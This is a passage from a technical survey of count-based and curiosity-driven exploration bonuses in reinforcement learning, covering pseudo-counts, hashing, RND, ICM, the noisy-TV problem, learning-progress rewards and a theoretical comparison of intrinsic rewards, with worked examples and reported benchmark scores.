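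Neural networks fit the theory of pseudo-counts badly. The theory requires the model to learn from each state exactly once, in the order the agent visits them, but networks usually train on random batches. Ostrovski and colleagues found that PixelCNN could learn in order after some minor tuning. The model must also be learning-positive, meaning that training on a state never makes that state less probable. Because a training step can overshoot and violate this condition, Ostrovski and colleagues treat any negative prediction gain as zero.

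The speed of learning was a harder problem. The theory requires the prediction gain to shrink as 1/n, but the network trained most reliably at a constant learning rate, which prevents pseudo-counts from growing properly. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore shrink the prediction gain themselves:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{1}{\exp\!\big(0.1\,n^{-1/2}\max(\mathrm{PG},0)\big)-1}$$

Here n is the total number of model updates, not the number of visits to the state. The pseudo-count is more of a novelty score than a count, since the same prediction gain of 0.405 gives about 2,500 after 10,000 updates and about 25,000 after a million.

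The PixelCNN bonus still worked well. Agents using it reached a higher maximum score than agents using the CTS bonus in 52 of 57 Atari games. The average maximum was 15,807 with PixelCNN and 8,359 with CTS in *Private Eye*, and 1,356 and 82 in *Venture*. CTS did better in *Montezuma's Revenge*, with 3,706 to PixelCNN's 2,514. These are averages of only three runs, so the figures for single games are uncertain.

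The learning algorithm mattered as much as the density model. A state's bonus shrinks with each visit, so the agent has to learn from it quickly, but ordinary Q-learning passes value back only one step at a time. Both teams therefore mixed the Q-learning target with a *Monte Carlo return*, the discounted sum of the rewards the agent actually received until the end of the episode. This passes a bonus back to every earlier state in the episode at once. In the games with the sparsest rewards, Ostrovski and colleagues found that neither the bonus nor the Monte Carlo return helped much alone, but combining them led to rapid progress.

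Results from Bellemare and colleagues also suggest that how well a bonus works depends on the learning algorithm. With a similar bonus, A3C, an algorithm that learns only from its latest experience, averaged 1,127 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* after 200 million frames. The Q-learning agent had averaged 3,439 after 100 million.

### Hashing states into buckets

Tang and colleagues avoid density models by counting groups of states instead of single states. A *hash function* φ turns each state into a short code, states with the same code share one count, and the bonus is β/√N(φ(s)). Their simplest version, SimHash, computes

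$$\phi(s) = \mathrm{sgn}\big(A\,g(s)\big)$$

where g(s) is the state as a list of numbers, A is a fixed matrix of random numbers with k rows, and sgn keeps only the sign of each result. Each row of A defines a random plane through the origin, and each sign records which side of that plane the state is on. This gives a code of k bits.

If two states are separated by an angle θ, measured from the origin, they agree on any one bit with probability 1 − θ/π. For an angle of 1.8 degrees, this probability is 0.99, so the states share a 16-bit code with probability 0.85 but a 256-bit code with probability only 0.08. The code length k therefore determines how similar two states must be for the agent to count them together.

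Hashing is fast and needs no training. In four simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, the agent reached the goal every time with this bonus, while the same agent with only random noise in its actions failed in all four. Hashing the raw pixels raised the average score in the Atari game *Frostbite* from 2,869 to 4,683, but the agent scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Raw pixels are a poor basis for similarity because a change of background can alter more of them than a movement of the character. Tang and colleagues therefore also tried hashing a coarse grid of average colours, which raised the *Montezuma's Revenge* score to 238. They also tried an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct the image. Adding noise to the code during training forced the network to keep the codes of different images far apart, so rounding each number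 to 0 or 1 lost little information. This version had the best *Frostbite* score, 5,214, but scored only 75 in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

A learned code also has to be stable. If further training changes the code for a familiar room, the room loses its old count and looks new again. Tang and colleagues reduced this problem by compressing the code further and updating the network only every third iteration.

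All of these *Montezuma's Revenge* scores are far below the 3,439 that Bellemare and colleagues reported. Tang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their learning algorithm, which does not reuse old experience. The difference in scores therefore can't be attributed to the quality of the counts alone.

### Counting through predicted visits

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2018), in *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation*, get a count from predictions that an agent can learn in much the same way as a value function. The *successor representation* gives, for each pair of states, the expected number of future visits to s′ from s, with later visits counting for less:

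$$\Psi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{S_t=s'\}\;\Big|\;S_0=s\Big]$$

The bracketed indicator is 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The agent is in exactly one state at every step, so the entries for any s add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Once the agent has learned the representation, this sum is the same for every state, so it can't measure novelty.

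While the agent is still learning, a small sum indicates few visits, because the estimates start at zero and rise each time the agent visits the state. With γ = 0.95 and a step size of 0.1, the sum is 0.1 after the first visit and ends at 20. Machado and colleagues use β divided by the sum as the bonus, which in this example falls from 10β to 0.05β.

They also prove a link to real counts for a modified version of the representation, Ψ̃, in which every state has one extra imaginary transition that leads nowhere. For a state with n visits, writing ‖Ψ̃(s)‖ for the sum of its entries,

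$$\frac{\gamma}{n+1}-\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; (1+\gamma)-\|\tilde\Psi(s)\| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{n+1}$$

These bounds are tight only if γ is small. They are 0.011 apart at γ = 0.1 but 18 apart at γ = 0.95, where the term that contains the count never exceeds 0.95. For realistic discount factors, the case for the method therefore rests on experiments.

In the river-swimming task from the last section, the sums did rise with the number of visits. The bonus increased the average return over 5,000 steps from 25,000 to 1.2 million. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeated the test with nearly the same result, and reached 3.0 million with a variant that also accounts for rewards along the way. In the six-armed task, the average rose from 0.25 million to 1.05 million, but the margin of error was 2.3 million.

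The method extends to images if a neural network predicts future features instead of future states. After 100 million frames of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent using this version averaged 1,395 points, compared with 1,672 for PixelCNN counts and 2,942 for CTS counts. It needed no density model, but it had to learn to predict the next screen. It scored 100 without this extra task, and 399 with the task but without the bonus.

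### Flipping coins

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) turns counting into an ordinary prediction problem. Each time the agent visits a state, it labels the visit +1 or −1 by flipping a fair coin. The average of a state's labels tends to get closer to zero as visits accumulate, so its size gives information about the number of visits.

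Let c₁, …, cₙ be the labels from n visits and z their average. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[z^2] = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[c_i c_j]$$

When i = j, cᵢcⱼ is the square of +1 or −1, which is 1. When i and j differ, the two flips are independent, so their product is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and averages zero. Only the n terms with i = j remain, so the expected square is n/n² = 1/n.

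A single coin gives a very noisy estimate. After three visits, z² is 1 if all three flips agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1/9 otherwise. The average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3, the correct value, but no single result is close to it. Lobel and colleagues therefore flip d coins per visit and average the d squares, which divides the variance by d.

With four coins, the labels from three visits might be (1, 1, −1, 1), (1, −1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1). Their average is (1/3, 1/3, −1, 1/3). The squares add up to 4/3, and dividing by four gives 1/3, which corresponds to a count of 3. The estimate is 3 in 42% of cases. In another 32%, no coin gives the same result on all three visits and the estimate is 9, so the method needs more coins in practice.

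A neural network, the Coin Flip Network, learns to predict the labels from the states, so the agent doesn't have to store these averages for each state. Because the flips are random, the output with the smallest squared error is the average of the labels for that state. The squared length of the output, divided by d, estimates 1/n, and the square root of that estimate is the 1/√n bonus. States that the network represents similarly get similar outputs, so they effectively share a count.

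This removes the special requirements on the density model. The network doesn't have to output probabilities, and it can train on random batches as often as necessary, but it needs a large store of past states with their labels. Lobel and colleagues improved accuracy by training more often on states that seem rare and by adding the output of a second, untrained network. With this second network, a new state starts with a pseudo-count near 1, and so a large bonus, instead of a bonus near zero.

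One test of the counts used a 42 × 42 grid world that the agent saw only as images. The Coin Flip Network's bonus was close to the correct one, while PixelCNN gave about the same bonus to states with one visit as to states with 25. Random network distillation, a popular bonus based on prediction errors, followed the true counts better than PixelCNN but with much more scatter.

More accurate counts didn't always produce better agents. In the grid world, the Coin Flip Network and random network distillation did about equally well, and on the standard version of *Montezuma's Revenge* all the exploration methods had similar scores. The Coin Flip Network did have an advantage when the game randomly ignored more of the agent's actions, which agrees with the theory, since the square-root bonus is meant to handle chance outcomes. The Coin Flip Network also beat random network distillation in six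 of nine simulated robot-arm tasks. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) has since applied coin-flip counts to the reasoning of language models.

### Which states count as the same

All of these methods group states, whether through a model's probabilities, a code or a network's outputs. Suppose an agent has seen 10,000 screens in one room and 100 in another, all slightly different, and β is 0.05. If it counts by room, the bonus is 0.0005 in the first room and 0.005 in the second, so the agent has a reason to visit the second. If it counts every screen separately, each screen has a count of 1 and the bonus is 0.05 in both rooms. If it counts the two rooms as one state, the bonus is about 0.0005 in both. Grouping too finely or too coarsely makes the bonus equal everywhere, so it no longer guides the agent.

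Tang and colleagues measured this by varying the length of their hash codes. These are the average scores after 50 million steps:

| Code length | *Frostbite* | *Venture* |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,869 | 121 |
| 16 bits | 3,326 | 0 |
| 64 bits | 4,029 | 218 |
| 128 bits | 3,932 | 142 |
| 256 bits | 4,683 | 263 |
| 512 bits | 1,117 | 306 |

No single code length suits every game. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 codes, too few to separate situations that differ in important ways. With 512 bits, the codes in *Frostbite* reflected trivial details of the image, and the agent did worse than with no bonus, but the same length gave the best score in *Venture*.

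A hash function needs to record relevant details as well as the right level of detail. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, Tang and colleagues hand-wrote a hash function that read the room number, the character's position to the nearest ten units and a few other facts from the game's memory. The agent scored 5,661. When they added the positions of the enemies in the first two rooms, the score fell to 1,672. The agent could now earn bonuses by watching enemies move, and it stopped looking for new rooms. When they replaced the enemy positions with random numbers, the agent scored 3,112, probably higher because random numbers, unlike moving enemies, don't make one place more rewarding to watch than another.

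A density model also groups states implicitly. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018) treats states as one group if the model always gives them nearly the same probability. It proves that exploring by group can be much faster, because the number of steps required depends on the number of groups instead of the number of states, but the agent may settle for a policy slightly worse than the best one.

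They also found that pseudo-counts can be much too high for such groups. Suppose a model spreads a group's probability evenly over its ten states, and 90 of the agent's 100 visits have been to that group. Each state has a probability of 0.09, and one more visit to the group raises it only to 0.0901. The formula then gives a pseudo-count of 827, although the whole group has had only 90 visits. The error arises because the derivation assigns the new visit to one state, while the model shares it among ten. The bonus is about a third of what it should be, so the agent explores too little. If only 10 of the 100 visits were to the group, the pseudo-count would be 11.1, which is nearly right. Ali Taïga and colleagues derive a corrected formula that removes the error, but it requires two updates of the density model at every step.

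Even when the counts are right, the bonus can fail to guide the agent to new states. In a test with nine connected rooms, Ali Taïga and colleagues used a density model that gave every position in a room the same probability. Every position in a room therefore earned the same bonus, which directed the agent towards new rooms but not towards the doors. The agent had to find the doors through random moves, and it failed completely when it made too few. When it succeeded, it collected more reward in the first 10,000 steps than an agent that counted every position separately, since it spent less time exploring.

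Newer methods must still choose a scale for similarity. *SUN* (2026) counts how many stored states lie within a fixed distance of a new one, so the distance sets the scale, as the code length does. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a uniform grid often puts neighbouring states in different cells, and counts learned codes instead.

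A more principled approach is to group states by what happens in them. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) builds on *bisimulation metrics*, which put two states at distance zero if their behaviour is indistinguishable, however different they look. States that are close under such a metric have similar optimal values, a kind of relevance that the enemy positions lacked. But the metric depends on rewards and transitions, and an agent that has not yet found a reward has little information about either.

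Researchers who know the task can group states by hand, and many still do. *TopoExplore* (2026) divides *Montezuma's Revenge* into cells by level, room, keys held and position, which it reads from the game's memory. Each cell is 8 units wide and 16 high.

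## Novelty, surprise and information

However a count groups states, it measures *novelty*, which is how rare a state is in the agent's experience. Two other quantities are also called curiosity: *surprise*, which is how badly the agent predicted what it observed, and *information gain*, which is how much an observation changed the agent's beliefs about how the world works. All three tend to be high when an agent enters an unfamiliar room, so they are easy to confuse, but they can reward very different behaviour.

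### One coin, three measures

Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. It therefore expects tails with probability 0.25. If the first toss comes up tails, the surprise, measured as log₂(1/probability), is 2 bits. The agent now knows that the coin is fair, so the information gain is 1 bit, all of its initial uncertainty. This is the first time it has seen tails, so a count bonus of 1/√N, where N includes this toss, is 1.

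After that, every toss has a surprise of 1 bit. The information gain is zero, because there is nothing left to learn about the coin. The count bonus falls slowly, reaching 0.14 once each side has come up fifty times. An agent rewarded for information would stop tossing at once, an agent rewarded for novelty would get less and less reward, and an agent rewarded for surprise could go on tossing forever for the same reward per toss.

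Information gain looks like the best of the three, but it is the hardest to compute, since the agent needs a probability for every way the world might work. A pseudo-count bonus is never smaller than the information gain under the conditions in the last section, but it can be much larger, as in the coin example. Most methods that work with images reward novelty or surprise instead. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, sorts intrinsic rewards into these two groups and points out that both have the drawback of fading as the agent gains experience.

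### Predicting only what matters to the agent

The obvious way to reward surprise is to train a network to predict the next screen and reward the agent for the network's errors. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses leaves moving in a breeze to explain the problem with this method. No model can predict the position of every leaf, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching a tree irrelevant to its task.

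Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) makes its predictions about a short list of features, φ(s), instead of pixels. It trains three networks together:

- An encoder turns each screen into features.
- An inverse model receives the features of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them.
- A forward model receives the features of the current screen and the action, and predicts the features of the next screen.

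The intrinsic reward is the forward model's error:

$$r_t^{\mathrm{i}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

where φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the scale. If the model predicts the features (0.5, 0.2) and the true ones are (0.9, 0.5), the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 and the reward is 0.125η.

The inverse model determines what the features contain. Moving leaves don't help predict which action the agent took, so the encoder isn't trained to record them. The inverse model also prevents a trivial solution, since an encoder trained only to reduce the forward model's prediction error could give every screen the same features.

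Pathak and colleagues want the features to cover both what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a car with another driver. Training the features to predict the agent's actions ensures only that they cover what the agent controls. They may leave out a car that is about to hit the agent if the car provides no information about the agent's last action.

They tested the module in a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*, where the only reward was for finding a vest about 350 steps from the farthest room. The curiosity reward was crucial to solving the sparse versions of this task. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that received no reward from the game got through a significant part of the first level.

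### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the prediction of the future altogether. Their method, RND, uses two networks that both look at the same screen. The *target* network f has random weights that never change, so it turns each screen into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The *predictor* f̂ trains on the screens the agent visits and learns to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is its error:

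$$r^{\mathrm{i}} = \big\|\hat f(s') - f(s')\big\|^2$$

The target's output has no meaning, but the predictor can learn to predict it accurately only for screens like the ones it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of images of one other digit, and then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of training images of that digit increased.

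In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target network exactly. The bonus would then be zero everywhere, even in places the agent had never seen. The digit experiment suggests that ordinary training does not generalize that far.

RND's bonus falls with repeated visits, as a count-based bonus does, but it has no fixed relation to the number of visits. Suppose the predictor stored each state separately and moved a tenth of the way to the target on each visit. The squared error would be multiplied by 0.81 each time. After 100 visits it would be less than a billionth of its starting value, whereas a 1/√N bonus would still be a tenth of its value at the first visit. New states can also start with different errors. If one starts at 4 and another at 1, the first still has the larger bonus after six visits (4 × 0.81⁶ ≈ 1.13), even if the agent has never visited the second. In a real network,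 states also share weights, so visiting one changes the bonuses of others.

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) identifies both problems, uneven bonuses at the start of training and inconsistent ones after many updates. To address them, it trains the predictor on a random distribution of targets instead of a single one, and computes the bonus from the statistics of that distribution. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) samples the target's output from a normal distribution, which is similar to the coin flips in the last section. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, but a network produces them, so similar states may have similar distributions.

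Despite these flaws, RND worked very well in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Without any reward from the game, agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. With the game's reward added, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. RND was the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's memory. Most of these experiments used 1.97 billion frames, about twenty times as many as the pseudo-count agent used in 2016. RND suits training on this scale because the bonus needs only one quick calculation per batch of screens, and 128 copies of the game can run in parallel.

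### The noisy television

The *noisy-TV problem* is the standard test of a curiosity reward. A television shows random pictures endlessly, and a forward model can never predict the next one, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors can get more reward by watching the screen than by exploring.

Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in what the network has to predict, a network that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first is a reason for the agent to explore more. RND removes the second and third because its target always gives the same output for the same screen and the predictor can represent that target. Researchers call uncertainty that more data would remove *epistemic*, and uncertainty that no amount of data would remove *aleatoric*.

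But a random picture is also new, so the television defeats counts as well. Pathak and colleagues point out that both exact counts and their extensions to large state spaces have this problem. The table shows how much a bonus of 1/√N pays in total over 10,000 steps, depending on what the agent does and how it counts:

| 10,000 steps spent on | Total bonus |
|---|---|
| 100 corridor states, visited equally often | 1,859 |
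| Random pictures, all different, each counted separately | 10,000 |
| Random pictures, all counted as one state | 199 |
| A television with 50 channels, shown equally often | 1,343 |

If every picture counts as a new state, the television yields more than five times as much bonus as the corridor, and the gap widens with time. By the last step, the bonus is 0.1 for a corridor state and still 1 for a new picture. If the agent counts all the pictures as one state, the television's bonus soon falls to almost nothing. This is an extreme case of the earlier problem of choosing what to count as the same state.

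The 50-channel television shows the difference between novelty and surprise. As each channel becomes familiar, the count bonus and the RND bonus both shrink. A forward model can learn all 50 pictures but still cannot predict which comes next, so its surprise stays at log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, at every step. RND solves this version of the problem, but *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that an RND agent can still get trapped when the supply of new pictures is large. The paper also cites an experiment in which exact counts reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, so the size of the trap matters for counts too.

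Whether the agent controls the noise also matters. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on. Noise that fills part of the view everywhere adds about the same reward in every place, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one place over another, although it can obscure smaller differences in reward. Noise on the wall of one room attracts the agent to that room. ICM can ignore both of these kinds of noise because the agent's actions don't affect them.

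This protection fails when the agent has a remote control. If pressing a button changes only the picture, the inverse model can detect the press only from the picture. The features then encode the picture, and the forward model can't predict them. Mavor-Parker and colleagues note that ICM agents had already got stuck this way in earlier experiments.

The trap can also occur without an added television. In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Each time the car leaves a maze and re-enters, the banks move to random places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues observed that an agent trained only on ICM's reward kept leaving and re-entering the maze and dropping dynamite, because it could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. Its game score rose because banks sometimes appeared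 on top of the car, but the share of the maze it covered fell sharply.

### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' remedy is to estimate how unpredictable each transition is and subtract that from the reward. Their network has two outputs for each pixel of the next screen, a prediction ŝ and a variance σ̂². Averaged over the pixels, the reward is

$$r^{\mathrm{i}} = (s' - \hat s)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2$$

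The network learns the variance by minimizing, for each pixel,

$$\frac{(s'-\hat s)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\hat\sigma^2$$

A large variance makes the first term small but the second large. With λ = 1, the best compromise is a variance equal to the average squared error. For static with an average squared error of 1, the variance settles at 1, and with η = 1 the average reward is zero. Behind a new door, the squared error might also be 1 but the predicted variance only 0.2, which leaves a reward of 0.8.

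In a grid world with four or six rooms, Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action that replaced about half of the agent's view with random values. An agent rewarded for plain prediction errors visited far fewer states than it did without the action, while the agent with the variance estimate was almost unaffected. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, they added an action that showed a random photograph. Their agent did better than RND, ICM and plain prediction error with the photographs, but RND and ICM did better without them. In *Bank Heist*, adding the variance estimate to ICM made it cover more of the maze but lowered its score.

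The weak point is that the network has to estimate how much of an error is noise before it has had time to learn. It may count error caused by lack of training as noise and subtract the part that should drive exploration. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their variance estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar inputs, which an exploring agent encounters constantly.

### Remembering past surprises

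Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, reward the novelty of a surprise instead of its size. They represent a surprise as the difference between prediction and observation for each feature, so two equally large surprises can have different patterns. If a pattern has occurred before, the agent should get little reward for it, however large the surprise is.

A *surprise memory* makes the comparison in two stages. A short-term store holds up to 128 surprises from the current episode and retrieves a blend of those most like the new one. An autoencoder then reconstructs both the new surprise and the retrieved blend, and its reconstruction error is the intrinsic reward. The short-term store reduces the reward for a repeated surprise within an episode, before the autoencoder has trained on it. The autoencoder retains patterns across episodes.

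White noise has no pattern for the autoencoder to learn. Le and colleagues conjecture that the autoencoder instead learns to copy its input to its output, which gives a small error even for noise it has never seen.

In their test, the agent searched a 3D maze for a red box and could watch static at any moment. The surprise memory improved RND's result by around 25%, to 0.9 out of 1. An agent with no intrinsic reward reached 0.85, and no other curiosity method in the test did better. The memory therefore did little more than offset the harm from RND's bonus. With the memory, static still earned the highest intrinsic rewards of anything the agent saw, though lower rewards than with RND alone.

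The memory brought larger gains on tasks with other distractions. In a grid world with moving obstacles, RND's average return was −0.14 without the memory and 0.71 with it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the memory raised RND's score from 2,475 to 5,187 after 50 million frames. In a longer run, it added only about 6% to the training time. On a task with lava to cross, the average return was 0.78 with no intrinsic reward, 0.25 with RND alone, and 0.71 with RND and the memory. RND alone did worst because the agent was drawn to hazards it couldn't predict.

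### Rewarding progress

The oldest proposal, from 1991, rewards *learning progress*, which is the decrease in prediction error, rather than the error itself. Static never gets easier to predict, so it earns no reward, and neither does a corridor that the model already predicts perfectly. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

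*Beyond Noisy-TVs* does it with two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. An error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error was before its latest update. Writing ε for the logarithm of the mean squared error, the reward is

$$r^{\mathrm{i}} = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_{\text{before}}] - \varepsilon_{\text{now}}$$

If the latest update halved the error for a corridor transition from 0.08 to 0.04, the reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the error for static was 1 both before and after the update, the reward is zero.

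A simpler design would keep a copy of the old dynamics model and compare its error with the new model's error on the same transition. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proves that the difference can be negative even when the agent has gained information, and that using the expected earlier error avoids this. Under the paper's assumptions, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. This lower bound doesn't prove that a larger reward always means more information.

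One experiment used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The progress reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The variance-based reward took about 400 steps to reach zero and favoured the random pairs until then.

A second experiment tested both kinds of noise in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. The progress agent visited the most places in both conditions, averaging 1,434 with random pixels on a wall of the middle room and 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier states in the episode did slightly better, visiting 1,276 places compared with about 1,269 for the progress agent.

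The cost of this robustness is clearer in a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. In the noisy version, the agent could choose to freeze the car and receive random observations. These are the average shares of position and speed combinations that five of the methods covered:

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
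| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The disagreement reward is high where several separately trained forward models make different predictions. The models all learn to predict the same average picture for static, so they eventually agree. The disagreement agent covered more than the learning-progress agent without noise and nearly as much with it. The six-point difference is based on five runs, and the learning-progress agent's results varied by about fifteen points between runs. ICM fell from nearly the best without noise to the worst with it, as expected from its weakness to noise that the agent can control.

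Learning progress also did well in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps and RND needed 50 million.

### A noisy room on the way to a goal

An agent can also avoid noise by having a definite goal. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies *single-goal contrastive RL*, which gives the agent one target state and no reward. The agent learns vectors for states and actions, trained so that an action's vector resembles those of the states that tend to follow it. It prefers actions whose vectors resemble the goal's. At the start, almost every state's vector resembles the goal's. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, training makes their vectors less like the goal's, so the agent moves on to states it has not ruled out.

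Bastankhah and colleagues compared this agent with one that used RND and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common method for training policies). The maze had four rooms on an 11 × 11 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The observation included an extra number that changed at random at every step in the bottom-left room and was always zero elsewhere.

The PPO agent with RND spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the single-goal agent, and this continued after it had found the goal. If each value of the random number is counted as a separate cell, the maze had 371 cells, 275 of them in the noisy room. The RND agent visited 91% of all cells and the single-goal agent 36%. Without noise, the maze had 121 cells, of which the RND agent visited 82% and the single-goal agent 90%.

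The noise had a much smaller effect on task success. Without noise, the single-goal agent succeeded 98% of the time and the RND agent 90%, and noise reduced these rates by about 8% and 11%. The comparison also doesn't test two novelty signals on equal terms, because the single-goal agent is given its goal state, while the RND agent gets no information from the reward until it finds the goal.

In another version, the extra number was a third dimension that the agent could move through freely but never needed. This version had no noise, but the RND agent still covered 65% of the space, compared with 40% for the single-goal agent. Filtering out randomness would not have helped, because the extra states were predictable and learnable but irrelevant.

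### The alarm that may never ring

These experiments all depend on how well a particular network learned, so a failure might come from the reward or from the learning. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (October 2026) leave out the learning and ask what the best possible policy for each reward would do.

The main example is a machine with an alarm and a display. The alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the display is on, it responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so the agent can't learn anything from it. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to one of two modes. *Inspection* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off. *Play* keeps the display on but does not reveal whether the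 alarm will ever ring. In both modes, every second observation after the start reports whether the alarm is ringing.

To say which mode explores better, they ask whether the record of one policy could stand in for the record of another. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if some procedure can turn A's record into a simulated record with the same probabilities as B's. The procedure may use random numbers and may wait for a longer record from A, but it has to work in every possible world without knowing which one is real. The remaining error is

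$$\delta = \inf_G\,\sup_w\; d\big(G(A_w),\,B_w\big)$$

where A_w and B_w are the distributions of the two policies' records in world w, G is the procedure, and d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For A to pass, this error has to approach zero as A's record grows, for every finite length of B's record.

An inspecting agent's record can be converted into a playing agent's by copying the alarm observations and generating the display from the known rule. The reverse conversion is impossible because, after a thousand silent observations, the playing agent's record is the same whether the alarm will ring on the next one or never ring. Any guess at the inspection result therefore has an error of at least one half in one of these two cases. A policy that inspects with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2, so only a policy that always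 inspects has zero error.

The count bonus, 1/√N̂ computed with the four-observation model from the last section, leads to the wrong choice. After inspection, nearly every observation is the same zero, so an inspecting agent can collect a total bonus of at most about 16.4 in 64 steps. An agent that keeps the display running spreads its observations over more labels and collects about 23. For every finite scoring horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the bonus skips the inspection. The proof does not show that 64 is the exact threshold. With an infinite horizon, every policy has an infinite total bonus and an average bonus of zero per step, so the bonus no longer favours either mode.

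Other rewards give these results when later rewards count for less (with a discount factor of at least 0.9 in the last column):

| Reward | Alarm | Four hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at each observation | Fails | – |
| Influence over later observations | Fails | – |
| Information gain | Passes | Passes |
| Squared change in beliefs | Passes | Passes |
| Absolute change in beliefs | Passes | Fails |

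Rewarding surprise fails because the display stays unpredictable. Rewarding influence, usually called *empowerment*, fails because the buttons give the agent one bit of control over the display whenever it is on. Rewarding an even spread of visits over states fails in a separate example.

In the four-bit example, the agent either learns four unknown bits at once or learns three of them one at a time and never learns the fourth. Learning all four at once changes the probabilities of the sixteen possible worlds by a total of 1.875. Learning three one at a time changes them by 1 each time, for a total of 3, so the absolute-change reward is higher for learning less. Information gain is 4 bits for learning all four and 3 bits for learning three.

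Information gain can also fail to reward better exploration in the alarm example. If the agent adds up its rewards forever without discounting, every policy earns 2 bits, including those that never inspect. This can't happen when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each one a nonzero probability. Under those conditions, information gain rewards every strict improvement in exploration. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every such improvement for any set of worlds, but no general algorithm can compute it.

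The theory is less complete for learning progress. A related reward is given for improvements in how compactly the agent can describe its past observations. If the method of description is fixed in advance, there is a two-button task in which one of the best policies presses the uninformative button. It is an open question whether this can still happen when the method takes the set of possible worlds into account.

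The criterion is strict because it must hold in every possible world. Under the probabilities in the example, the alarm has an even chance of never ringing, and each later ringing time is half as likely as the one before. A playing agent that has heard nothing at the first ten opportunities can be 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring. On average, skipping the inspection loses it very little.

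The claim also covers only policies that maximize each reward exactly. A learning agent tries many policies during training, so its data may contain evidence that its final policy would never collect. If the machine could be restarted with the same alarm, an agent that began by choosing among its three actions at random would inspect on about a third of its early runs. Its training data would then contain the answer long before it learned to prefer the display.

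## Novelty over a lifetime and novelty within an episode

Most of the bonuses described so far measure *lifelong novelty*, which is how rare a state is in the agent's experience since training began. *Episodic novelty* is how rare the state is in the current episode. An agent that uses it clears its record of visited states at the start of each episode, so every state is new again.

### Why a lifelong bonus runs out

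Under a bonus of 1/√N, the 10,000th visit to a room earns the agent a hundredth of what the first visit did. Designers want the bonus to fade so that the agent ends up working for the task's reward. But Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Never Give Up* that once a state has lost its novelty, the agent has no incentive to return to it, even if it could still learn something by going on from there, such as what is behind an unopened door.

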